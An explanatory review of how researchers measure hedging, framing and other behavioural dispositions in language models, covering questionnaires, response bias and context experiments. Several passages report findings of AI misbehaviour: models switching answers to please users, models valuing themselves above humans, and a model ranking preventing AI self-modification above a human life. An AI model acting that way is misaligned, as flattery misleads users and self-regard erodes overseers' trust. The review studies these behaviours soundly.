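# Behavioural dispositions of large language models: hedging, framing and default rhetoric across contexts

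## What counts as a disposition in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most people use one through a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. A behavioural disposition is a model's tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of situations, whether or not the user asked for it. Three such tendencies are hedging (weakening a claim through wording), framing (choosing what to stress) and default rhetoric (repeating the same figures of speech whatever the subject).

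Suppose a user asks an assistant whether working from home makes people more productive. The reply opens with "it depends", gives the gains and the losses a paragraph each, of equal length, and ends by recommending an arrangement that is "flexible, intentional and sustainable". The user did not ask for the caution, the balance or the list of three adjectives.

One reply like this proves little, because it may be a fluke, the question may be one that any careful person would answer with "it depends", or the company behind the product may have told the assistant to stay neutral. Psychologists faced the same problem with people. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that traits predict a single act poorly but predict a person's typical conduct over long periods very well. *Character and Consistency*, a chapter on moral psychology, adds that behaviour nearly everyone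 would show in a situation is weak evidence about any one person. Evidence of a disposition in a model therefore has to come from many replies, compared with what other models or people write in the same context.

### How a reply comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near 0, the software takes the most likely token almost every time. At 1.0, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so if the model gives a 40% probability to opening with "it depends", about four replies in ten will open that way. The rate of a behaviour across many replies therefore describes a model better than any single transcript.

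The system prompt and post-training also shape the probabilities. The system prompt is a block of instructions that a product's operator places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. If it includes the line "present both sides of political questions", the assistant will balance because of that line, and a tester who doesn't know about it will attribute the balance to the model. Before a model is used in a product, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing (pre-training), and developers then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example dialogues and afterwards on preferences or rewards (post-training). Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, note that developers deliberately cultivate a model's disposition during post-training. This doesn't establish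 that anyone intended the triplets.

### Disposition, propensity and capability

A workable definition of a disposition is the rate of a behaviour in each of a stated set of contexts. By this definition, "this model hedges" is incomplete because it gives no rate or context. A complete claim, which other people could check, would be "this model hedges in 60% of replies to requests for personal advice and in 15% of its explanations of code, at temperature 1.0 and without a system prompt".

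It is safer to begin with a minimal definition of a disposition, as an observable regularity in a model's behaviour, because one can establish a regularity before explaining it. *Narrative Landscape* (2026), a study of the choices models make in storytelling, takes this approach and treats dispositions as "empirically observable regularities". Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, instead define them as "the underlying tendencies that shape people's responses in social contexts", but a count of outputs cannot establish that a tendency is underlying. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises this objection, arguing that a model that behaves well because of its prompt can match a model trained to behave well for as long as the test lasts. The rate of a behaviour also doesn't show whether a habit or a goal produces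 it.

Evaluators often say "propensity" for much the same thing. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally distinguish a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. For example, an assistant that gives a flat yes or no about remote work when the user insists has shown that it can, but its propensity is what it writes when nobody insists. Their battery has scoring rubrics for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and conformity, but not hedging. The nearest entry is ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer like an expert without the necessary information, which is close to the opposite of hedging.

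The two notions also differ in their mathematics. Standard test theory assumes that more ability never hurts, so the chance of success only rises with it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replace that rising curve with a hill for propensities:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the model's level of the propensity, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a sets how steeply success falls at those limits, and A scales the peak. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1, which leaves the ordinary capability curve. Hedging fits the hill-shaped curve well, since a weather forecast with no hedging overstates its certainty, while a recipe in which every step "may" help is useless.

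Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also warn that tests confound disposition with capability when situations vary in difficulty. This is a particular concern for hedging, because a model that qualifies its answers more often on hard questions may know less about them, in which case the extra hedges reflect its knowledge.

### What can change between two measurements

In rough order from the smallest change in context to the largest, a tester can draw a new sample from the same prompt, paraphrase the prompt, translate it, embed the question in a different task, assign the model a persona, or let a long conversation run before asking. This order is a rule of thumb based on how much of the model's input changes and how much the change alters the task. Measured effects only partly follow it.

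Resampling a model's reply to the same prompt changes only the random draw. Taubenfeld's group sampled 20 replies at temperature 1.0 to each of about 2,260 dilemmas in which a user seeks advice. Even where human annotators split evenly, a model's replies mostly agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. However, the researchers had told the models to commit to one course of action because they otherwise tended to hedge, so the high agreement is about which side a model picks when told to choose. Some models are also less consistent than others. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) put identical situations to six models 30 times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly the same estimate of the risk every time, while Qwen3-Max's estimates in a drone-navigation task had a standard deviation of about half their mean.

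Paraphrasing a prompt usually has little effect. In *Stable Personas* (2026), where models played characters with stronger or weaker signs of ADHD, the wording of the prompt explained under 1% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs under identical conditions accounted for about 7%. The evidence on translation is mixed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results of an earlier study of pairwise choices held across seven languages, whereas scores on questionnaires written for humans changed with the language of the prompt.

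Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task shifted the models' choices far more than paraphrasing the prompt or changing the temperature did. A new task brings with it a new audience, register and point of view. The bare question normally used in testing is also a context with its own results, and there is no special reason to treat those results as the model's true disposition.

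A persona goes further because it tells the model to speak as somebody else. *EigenBench* (2025) crossed five models with five personas (one of them neutral) and scored the 25 combinations on value alignment. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance and the model for 21%. *EigenBench* reads the 21% as proof that the model's own tendencies partly survive the persona. The 79% can also be read as proof that a single paragraph of instructions outweighs the choice of developer. Both readings are sound, but neither tells us much about unprompted habits, since a model that plays a utilitarian convincingly is following an instruction. In *Stable Personas*, the runs without a persona were the unsteady ones.

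Long conversations belong at the end of the list because the model's own earlier words become part of its input. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), scores for the simulated patients varied by only 2 to 4% across 50 independent runs in five of six models, but they rose gradually over nine exchanges of neutral talk in four of the five models tested. Resampling can therefore reveal little about the effect of a long conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Several models switched their answer to please the user 75 to 100% of the time in a fresh session, but hardly ever did so when a self-report favouring independence came earlier in the same session. The same experiment also measured stereotyping, which did not change. How much a conversation matters depends on the behaviour and on what the conversation contains.

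A model's behaviour can also change when the tester changes nothing, because companies update models without renaming them. A measured rate is therefore of little use without a date. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), the rate at which agents gave to a partner they had no information about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, under the same model name. The direction of several effects did not change (a bad report about a partner still reduced giving).

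### Three senses of consistency

Researchers who disagree about whether models are "consistent" often mean different things by the word. It can mean that a model shows the same level of a behaviour in every context. It can also mean that a group of models keeps the same ranking across contexts, even if all their levels change. Or it can mean that a model's behaviour varies in the same way in every measurement, high in some contexts and low in others.

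An invented example makes the difference plain. The figures are the percentage of answers that contain a hedge.

| Context | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | 38 | 5 | 10 |
| Explanation of code | 39 | 15 | 20 |
| News summary | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Personal advice | 41 | 60 | 65 |
| Medical question | 42 | 90 | 95 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 45 |

Models A and B hedge equally often on average, but only A's tendency to hedge is independent of context. With 20 answers per context, sampling error is about 11 percentage points, so A's small differences between contexts could be due to chance. B's average is nearly useless for prediction, because a forecast of 40% for each context would be off by 28 points on average. But if B's rates in the five contexts are the same next month, anyone who knows the context can predict B as well as A. C hedges more than B in every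 context, so their ranking is stable even though their rates vary. The ranking of A and B depends on context, since A hedges more in news summaries and B hedges more in personal advice.

Another weakness of the average is that it depends on the mix of contexts in the test. If medical questions made up four-fifths of the test and the other contexts split the rest equally, B's overall rate would jump to 77.5%, while A's would barely change, to 41.5%. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues raise this problem with single propensity scores.

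Personality psychologists used to average people's behaviour over situations and treat the differences as noise. *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* argues that stable "if … then …" patterns, such as doing one thing in situation A and another in situation B, are themselves a form of consistency. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) applied two related ideas to language models: rank-order stability and ipsative stability (how well one individual's values keep their order relative to each other). The individuals were characters that the models played, and the rankings were less stable in the models of that time than in people.

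Newer evidence offers more support for dispositions in models, though how much depends on the sense of the term. On ranking, Sun and colleagues compared models' risk-taking in drone navigation, hospital triage and investment. Five of six models kept the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two. The paper reports perfect agreement, but that result excludes Grok 4. With so few models, including it is enough to lower the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others to 0.33.

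*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real counterpart to the table for levels and patterns. The study gave nine open-weight models, all from the 2024 generation or fine-tuned from it, scenarios with two equally sensible options. It measured 20 behaviours in four settings: choosing for themselves, giving everyday advice, giving advice on a task, and carrying the task out. Within one setting, two halves of the scenarios produced almost the same profile of a model (a correlation of 0.933). Between settings, the correlation averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97, and a model's rate for a single behaviour typically spanned 23 percentage points. These models fall somewhere between A and B, because their profiles are reproducible within a setting but only partly the same across settings. The figures do not carry over directly to hedging, because they come from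 forced choices rather than free prose.

### Hedges, frames and figures of speech

A hedge is wording that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "might", "probably" or "it depends". People commonly call three different behaviours hedging, and a model can easily show one without the others.

- A hedge about truth: "This drug probably shortens the illness by a day." One can compare it with the evidence, and if the evidence is weak the hedge is correct.
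- Both-sides balancing: "Supporters point to lower rents, while critics expect fewer new homes." Each half may be stated with full confidence. The reply withholds a verdict, and the fair comparison is with how opinion or expertise in fact divides.
- A safety disclaimer: "Consult a doctor before changing your dose." It guards against harm or blame and implies no doubt about the sentence before it.

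A program that counts "may" and "might" will detect the first of these but miss most of the others, while a judge looking for any refusal to commit will group them all together. Two studies can therefore correctly report opposite trends in "hedging" for the same model.

Stance is the side of an issue that a response favours. It is independent of hedging, so a response can take a side and still hedge, as in "rent control probably does more harm than good". Stance is also independent of framing, which is the choice of what to stress and which terms to use. A news summary can take no side on a rent law and still call it "tenant protection" throughout rather than "price controls".

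That kind of framing is something a model does. The literature also uses "framing" for a different property, a model's sensitivity to how a prompt presents the same facts. Researchers measure the first by giving the model neutral material and coding what it stresses, and the second by rewording the material and checking whether the response changes. A model could frame every story in economic terms and still be unaffected by the wording of its prompts. Sensitivity can also differ between versions of a model. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, one snapshot of a model responded strongly to evidence given as percentages, and another did not.

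Default rhetoric covers the rhetorical devices that a model uses when the request leaves the form open, such as groups of three, the "not only this but that" construction, and a closing sentence that draws a moral from a practical answer. Human writers use all of these too, so a group of three at the end of a bug report is stronger evidence of a model's disposition than one at the end of a wedding speech, which is almost no evidence because the device is conventional there.

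## Questionnaires and scenario tests

The quickest way to look for a disposition is to ask the model about itself. Researchers can give a model a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people and, within minutes, compare its answers with those of thousands of human respondents. The questionnaires used most with models measure the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Other instruments measure willingness to take risks, through statements about oneself or tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Meyer and colleagues cite studies that used such instruments to describe models as risk-averse or liberal-leaning. Safety testers would like to know in advance which models are prone to risky choices, and social scientists who use models in place of human participants need to know the models' dispositions.

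A questionnaire score is evidence of a disposition only if it generalises beyond the items used. A model that scores high on neuroticism, for example, should also score high on new neuroticism items and behave differently from a model that scores low. Getting the same score twice from the same items is not enough, because a model that answers "4" to every statement would also get the same score each time.

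### Telling a trait from a response bias

A response bias is a tendency to pick one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Questionnaire designers guard against it with reverse-keyed items. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreement indicates more neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less. An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A respondent who tends to pick high numbers agrees with both. The same method works in a lottery task if the risky lottery is sometimes option A and sometimes option B.

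Meyer and colleagues turn this idea into an equation for the answer x that a respondent gives to an item:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. A forward answer is therefore θ + b plus noise, and a reverse answer is 2m − θ + b plus noise. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is the mean answer to the forward items and R the mean answer to the reverse items, subtracting R from F cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

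θ̂ = m + ½(F − R)

b̂ = ½(F + R) − m

Two invented models show the difference this makes.

| | F | R | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Model E | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |

Whether D looks neurotic or calm depends on which items the scale includes. With only forward items, D and E would both score 4.2 and look equally neurotic. With only reverse items, D would look calm, because researchers flip those answers before scoring them, turning its 3.8 into 2.2. D agrees both that it worries and that it stays calm, so its trait estimate from both kinds of item is barely above the midpoint.

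The equation leaves out some answering habits, such as favouring the middle of the scale or both extremes, but it is still enough to test whether a group of models differ in the way D and E do.

### How 56 models differ on human scales

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, 46 open-weight (downloadable) and 10 proprietary. They presented each item in a fresh chat at temperature 0. For comparison, they had answers from 20,993 people. They also used 24 risk instruments, some self-descriptions and some tasks, which 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. That makes 29 instruments, counting each Big Five trait as one.

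The main test is the correlation between F and R across respondents. It is negative if respondents differ mostly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R, and positive if they differ mostly in bias, because F and R then rise and fall together. The correlations ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism among people, and from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion among models.

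One can convert these correlations into shares of variation. If trait and bias vary independently and the noise has averaged out, then

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

where ρ is the correlation between F and R, σ_b² is the variance of the bias across respondents and σ_θ² is the variance of the trait. Rearranging gives the share due to bias, which is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, the models' correlation of +0.68 gives 84%, and the human correlation of −0.82 gives 9%. Over all five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

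The result holds without the five of the 56 models that gave the same number to every item. Excluding them lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, which by the same formula still puts the share of bias at 78–87%. Model size is a more serious concern, because the median model had only 7.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a leading commercial system is likely to have. Among the open models, bias declined only weakly with size. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double that person's on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate the shares separately, so the figure of 81–90% mainly describes small open models.

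The study also undermines a common defence of these questionnaires, that the answers are consistent with one another. Researchers usually measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when answers to different items move together. In models, consistency depended almost entirely on the proportion of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the two was −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. Where few or no items were reversed, alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as good evidence of a single trait. Where half were reversed, alpha fell to around zero or below, and to −0.52 on one task. The pattern held under ten ways of prompting, and tasks were no better than self-descriptions.

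These results refute claims such as "this model is more neurotic than that one" when they rest on a borrowed scale with few reversed items. They do not show that models lack dispositions, and Meyer and colleagues warn against that conclusion. Many of the items presuppose a body or a social life ("I like to go to parties"), so the questionnaires may be at fault. A share of the variation between models also doesn't measure what all of them have in common. If all 56 hedged in 60% of their answers, hedging would contribute nothing to the differences between them, even though they would all be heavy hedgers. In this case the models' trait estimates were close to the midpoint, so the data probably don't conceal a strong common personality.

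Each model's response bias was stable in direction and size, especially within a single questionnaire and less so between self-descriptions and tasks. Some models favoured the top of the scale and others the bottom, which is hard to explain as a general eagerness to agree instilled by post-training. A tendency to choose high numbers is a disposition in the minimal sense of an observable regularity, though it is not the disposition the scale is named after.

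### Peculiarities that bias does not explain

Bias may account for most of the differences between models on these scales. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) examines whether individual differences remain without it, using single words instead of statements about the self. Wulff also co-wrote the study of 56 models. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how positive, concrete, moral and masculine or feminine each word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale at temperature 1.0, for a total of 74.9 million ratings.

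Repeated ratings of the same words by every model make it possible to split each rating into parts:

y = μ + τ(word) + β(model) + ι(model, word) + ε

The term μ is the overall average rating, τ is how far a word's average across models differs from μ, β is a model's general tendency to rate high or low, and ε is noise between repetitions. The idiosyncrasy, ι, is how far a model departs from the others on a given word after subtracting its general tendency. Suppose the average rating for arousal is 4.0, the models on average rate "thunder" 2.0 points higher, and one model's ratings are generally 0.5 higher than the others'. Its expected rating for "thunder" is 4.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 6.5. If its five ratings average 7.3, the idiosyncrasy is about 0.8, and the scatter among the five is noise.

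Agreement between models accounted for 32.1% of the variation, and idiosyncrasy for 16.9% on average. The idiosyncratic share was lowest for how positive a word is (4.8%) and highest for its association with gender (34.0%). In simulated data without any idiosyncrasy, the same analysis produced an idiosyncratic share of less than 0.033%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A model's deviations were also related across scales. Its deviations on 13 of the scales predicted its deviations on the fourteenth 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' deviations did.

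This is compatible with the questionnaire results because the two percentages measure shares of different things. The 81–90% is a share of the differences between models' average scores on a scale, whereas the 16.9% is a share of all the variation in individual ratings, much of which arises because words differ. Averaging also hides quirks on particular items. If a model agrees unusually strongly with one neuroticism item and unusually weakly with another, the deviations cancel in its scale score, and the equation for questionnaires counts them as noise. A set of models can therefore have similar "neuroticism", differ in how readily they give high ratings, and still each have reproducible quirks on particular items. Such quirks resemble the stable "if … then …" patterns that personality psychologists found in people.

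A quirk in how a model rates single words may not show up in how it writes. Kriegmair and Wulff suggest that ratings across such a large vocabulary show how a model would evaluate almost any situation, which is a lot to infer from numbers given in response to isolated words. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the quirks persist in richer contexts or predict what models do.

### Reordering and rewording the items

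A model's answer to a questionnaire item depends partly on the items that come before it. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave open models 71 items on the Big Five and three "dark" traits, such as narcissism. They asked all the items in a single conversation and repeated the questionnaire in 250 random orders. Most runs were at temperature 0, so random sampling could not account for the changes in answers. Larger models were steadier, but even those above 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 for individual items on a five-point scale.

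An item that received a 4 in nine orders out of ten and a 5 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3. This is a modest variation for one item, and an average over many items would vary less, unless some orders shift all the answers in the same direction. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, which goes well beyond the evidence. The main runs included only one model above 400 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. The human figures in the paper describe how people differ from one another, not how much one person's answers would change over 250 sittings.

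Rewording each item in 100 ways added to the variation from reordering in the four largest models, but made no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made small models' answers much less consistent and large models' answers more consistent. Letting a model reason before it answered generally increased the variation between runs, even though the models mostly assigned higher probabilities to their answers. A model's confidence in an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it will give the same answer again.

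The researchers also rewrote the items to suit a chatbot, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers were no more consistent. Human vocabulary alone therefore does not explain the inconsistency, although it could still be why the scores mean little.

### Replacing self-description with advice

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's self-description by inferring its preferences from large numbers of paired choices. Taubenfeld and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, instead turned questionnaire items into requests for advice. From 260 statements in questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, they kept the 155 that made sense as recommendations. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation to do so when upset with someone. A language model then wrote 16 short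 dilemmas for each statement, each with one course of action that follows the recommendation and one that goes against it. Three annotators checked each of the 2,480 scenarios, and 2,262 passed. To test the annotators' attention, the researchers attached the wrong statements to 100 scenarios, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550 then chose the better action, and 25 models answered in their own words. Another model matched each answer to one of the two actions, and its labels agreed with the researchers' in all 100 answers sampled. Because the models wrote free text, they could not favour option "A" or high numbers, but the order in which a user mentions two options could still sway the answer.

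In scenarios where at least eight of the ten people agreed, some of the leading models recommended the opposite 15–20% of the time, and models under 25 billion parameters often performed close to chance. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. In another, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as their team is. Nine of the ten people thought the manager should hide this fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

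In scenarios that divided people, each model usually gave the same answer from one sample to the next, and the models tended to agree with each other. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families, on average more than 83% of the answers favoured the same action. A comparison of the models' scores would not show this shared tendency. The models can still differ, since up to two in ten can favour a different action in a given scenario, and the same models may do so repeatedly. Taubenfeld and colleagues did find that leading models differed substantially in how often they supported a given trait in these scenarios.

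Because the models had to commit to one action, the study did not measure how often they would hedge without that requirement. The human participants could choose a neutral answer, and did so in 7% of cases. When the researchers read replies written without the requirement, they found that behind a non-committal reply the model often had an underlying inclination that a user could draw out, so a balanced reply does not necessarily mean the model is indifferent between the options.

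### Whether self-descriptions predict behaviour

Because the scenarios came from questionnaire items, Taubenfeld and colleagues could ask the models to rate those items and compare the ratings with the advice they gave. They used only scenarios that had divided people, so that an obviously right answer would not override a model's own tendency. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

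That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because 50% is not a natural zero point. The rate depends on how tempting the impulsive option is in each dilemma, and people chose that option about 42% of the time across all the impulsiveness scenarios. The comparison between models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where the midpoint lies. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice.

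Models might describe themselves accurately if questionnaires asked about things models do instead of human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new items about behaviours such as hedging, unrequested disclaimers and needless refusals. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, two of which matter here: guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help). The questionnaire's internal consistency was excellent by the usual standards, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every group.

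Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. Across the models, the average correlation between self-description and human ratings was 0.09. For guardedness it was −0.14, even though this was the trait people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-described verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

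Contreras also had three language models judge the replies. For responsiveness, a group of items about adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have thought it valid. The difference between the correlations was only just significant in a single test, so it needs replication.

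*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports more encouraging results. It tested 11 models, varying how specific the questions were, whether questions and behaviour shared a conversation, and whether the model had a persona. A general item was "I see myself as someone who is cautious". A specific one named the task, for instance by asking whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. General Big Five items did not predict honesty, sycophancy or risk-taking, with correlations of at most 0.07. Specific items predicted behaviour much better, at least within the same conversation.

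| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving way to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The separation matters because a self-description may work partly as an instruction within a shared conversation. In the sycophancy row, the models' self-descriptions were fairly similar between the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). For stereotyped associations, the relation was negative in both set-ups, as models that more firmly stated an intention to sort words without bias tended to sort them in a more stereotyped way. With the behaviours pooled for each model, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relation across separate conversations.

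The correlations in this table also differ from those of Contreras because they compare one model with itself under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, whereas Contreras compared models with one another. A system prompt that makes a model both promise more honesty and behave more honestly would raise the correlation within that model, but that correlation would not show which of two models is more honest. The 0.53 for honesty is therefore compatible with the near-zero correlations across models. Only correlations across models are relevant to whether a questionnaire can replace a comparison of their behaviour.

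Giving models personas did not bring their self-descriptions closer to their behaviour. When *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* assigned each model 30 different personas, the self-descriptions generally became steadier from one conversation to the next, and in about half of the combinations of model and task they also became more varied. Their link to behaviour stayed near zero for sycophancy (0.09) and weakened for honesty, from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its assistant a cautious persona could therefore get an assistant that reliably calls itself cautious but still takes the same risks as before.

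## Experiments that change the context and keep the question

A model's description of itself is a poor guide to its behaviour, so researchers can study its choices instead. They give the model the same choice in different versions, changing one feature of the context. For example, they might ask whether France or Brazil has the more interesting culture, first as a standalone question and then while the model is writing a news article. Because the question stays the same, any change in the answers comes from the context or from chance. Repeating each version many times shows how much the answers vary by chance.

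With several models and several contexts, one can divide the variation in the answers into parts:

y = μ + model + context + (model × context) + noise

As in the equation for word ratings, μ is the overall average. The model and context terms are how far the average for one model or one context is from μ. The interaction term, model × context, is how much a model's reaction to a context differs from the other models' reactions. In this invented example, each figure is the percentage of trials in which a model picks France.

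| | News article | Reddit post | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model H | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Model J | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Model K | 30 | 70 | 50 |

In a study of only G and H, model and context would each account for half of the variation, because the two models differ by 20 points in both contexts and both drop by 20 points on Reddit. In a study of only J and K, the interaction between model and context would account for all of it, because both models and both contexts average 50%. A shift that every model shares is mainly evidence about the task, while an interaction is evidence about individual models but can only be described context by context.

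### Utilities from paired choices

The main claim being tested is that a model has a single set of values, which its choices reveal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked which state of the world the models would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked "A" would count as indifferent.

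They then estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much the model values it. In the Thurstonian model they used, an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If the two means are equal, the model picks x half the time. If x's mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, it picks x 84% of the time. The more closely these utilities reproduce a model's choices, the more coherent the choices are, in the sense that they fit a single ranking.

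Larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in under 1%. Mazeika's group concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", and reported cases in which models valued themselves above humans.

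This is good evidence that large models don't answer at random, but weaker evidence that they have a single set of values, because a model could have a different ranking in each of five contexts, all free of cycles. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results held after translation, rephrasing, new option labels and unrelated text before the question, but none of these changes gives the model a different job.

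### The same choices in different writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues had five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between two options, either within one of four writing tasks or in response to the bare question. For the writing tasks, they added a line before the options saying what the model was writing and a line after them instructing it to reason within that task. The model could then write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it chose. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on four subjective traits (such as having "better vibes") and two objective ones (life expectancy and democracy). In the other, they compared 50 outcomes of the kind that Mazeika's group used. The two experiments produced over 1.2 million choices.

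For the countries, the researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context also had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons, compared with 5% for changing the temperature and 10% (3 of 30) for paraphrasing. The temperature result matches the rate expected from chance, and the paraphrasing sample is too small to distinguish its result from chance.

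The 37% is the share of shifts that the test could detect. With thousands of choices in each comparison, it could detect even small shifts, so their size is more informative. On the subjective traits, the gap between the average ranks of Global North and Global South countries (roughly, richer and poorer ones) changed by 1.9 positions out of 15 between contexts, compared with 0.4 on the objective traits. All five models moved towards the Global South in the video script and towards the Global North when they answered the bare question. An audit using only the bare question would therefore overstate how much these models generally favour the Global North.

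Rankings of the 50 outcomes in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. The correlation was high partly because the list ranged from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and no ordinary writing task would reverse the order of those two. Finer distinctions were less stable. On average, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, although the mean shift was only 2.5 places out of 50.

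Trhlik's group concludes that the instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation, the subjects of most concern to safety researchers, but its figures offer little support for this. Ranks shifted significantly in 24% of comparisons for human life and 22% for self-preservation, against 22% overall. Animal welfare was the least stable subject, at 34%, and world events the most stable, at 7%. Individual reversals can still matter, and a safety test that used only the bare question would have missed one in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When writing a school essay, the model ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

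### How exchange rates move

An exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities. Suppose, for example, that "no change" has a utility of 0. While writing a news article, a model gives saving a life a utility of 6 and receiving $1 million a utility of 2, so the exchange rate is 3. While writing a Reddit post, it gives them 5 and 4, so the rate is 1.25. The model ranks the life above the money both times, but the rate in the news article is 2.4 times the rate in the Reddit post.

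This is close to what Trhlik and colleagues found. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The ratio was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

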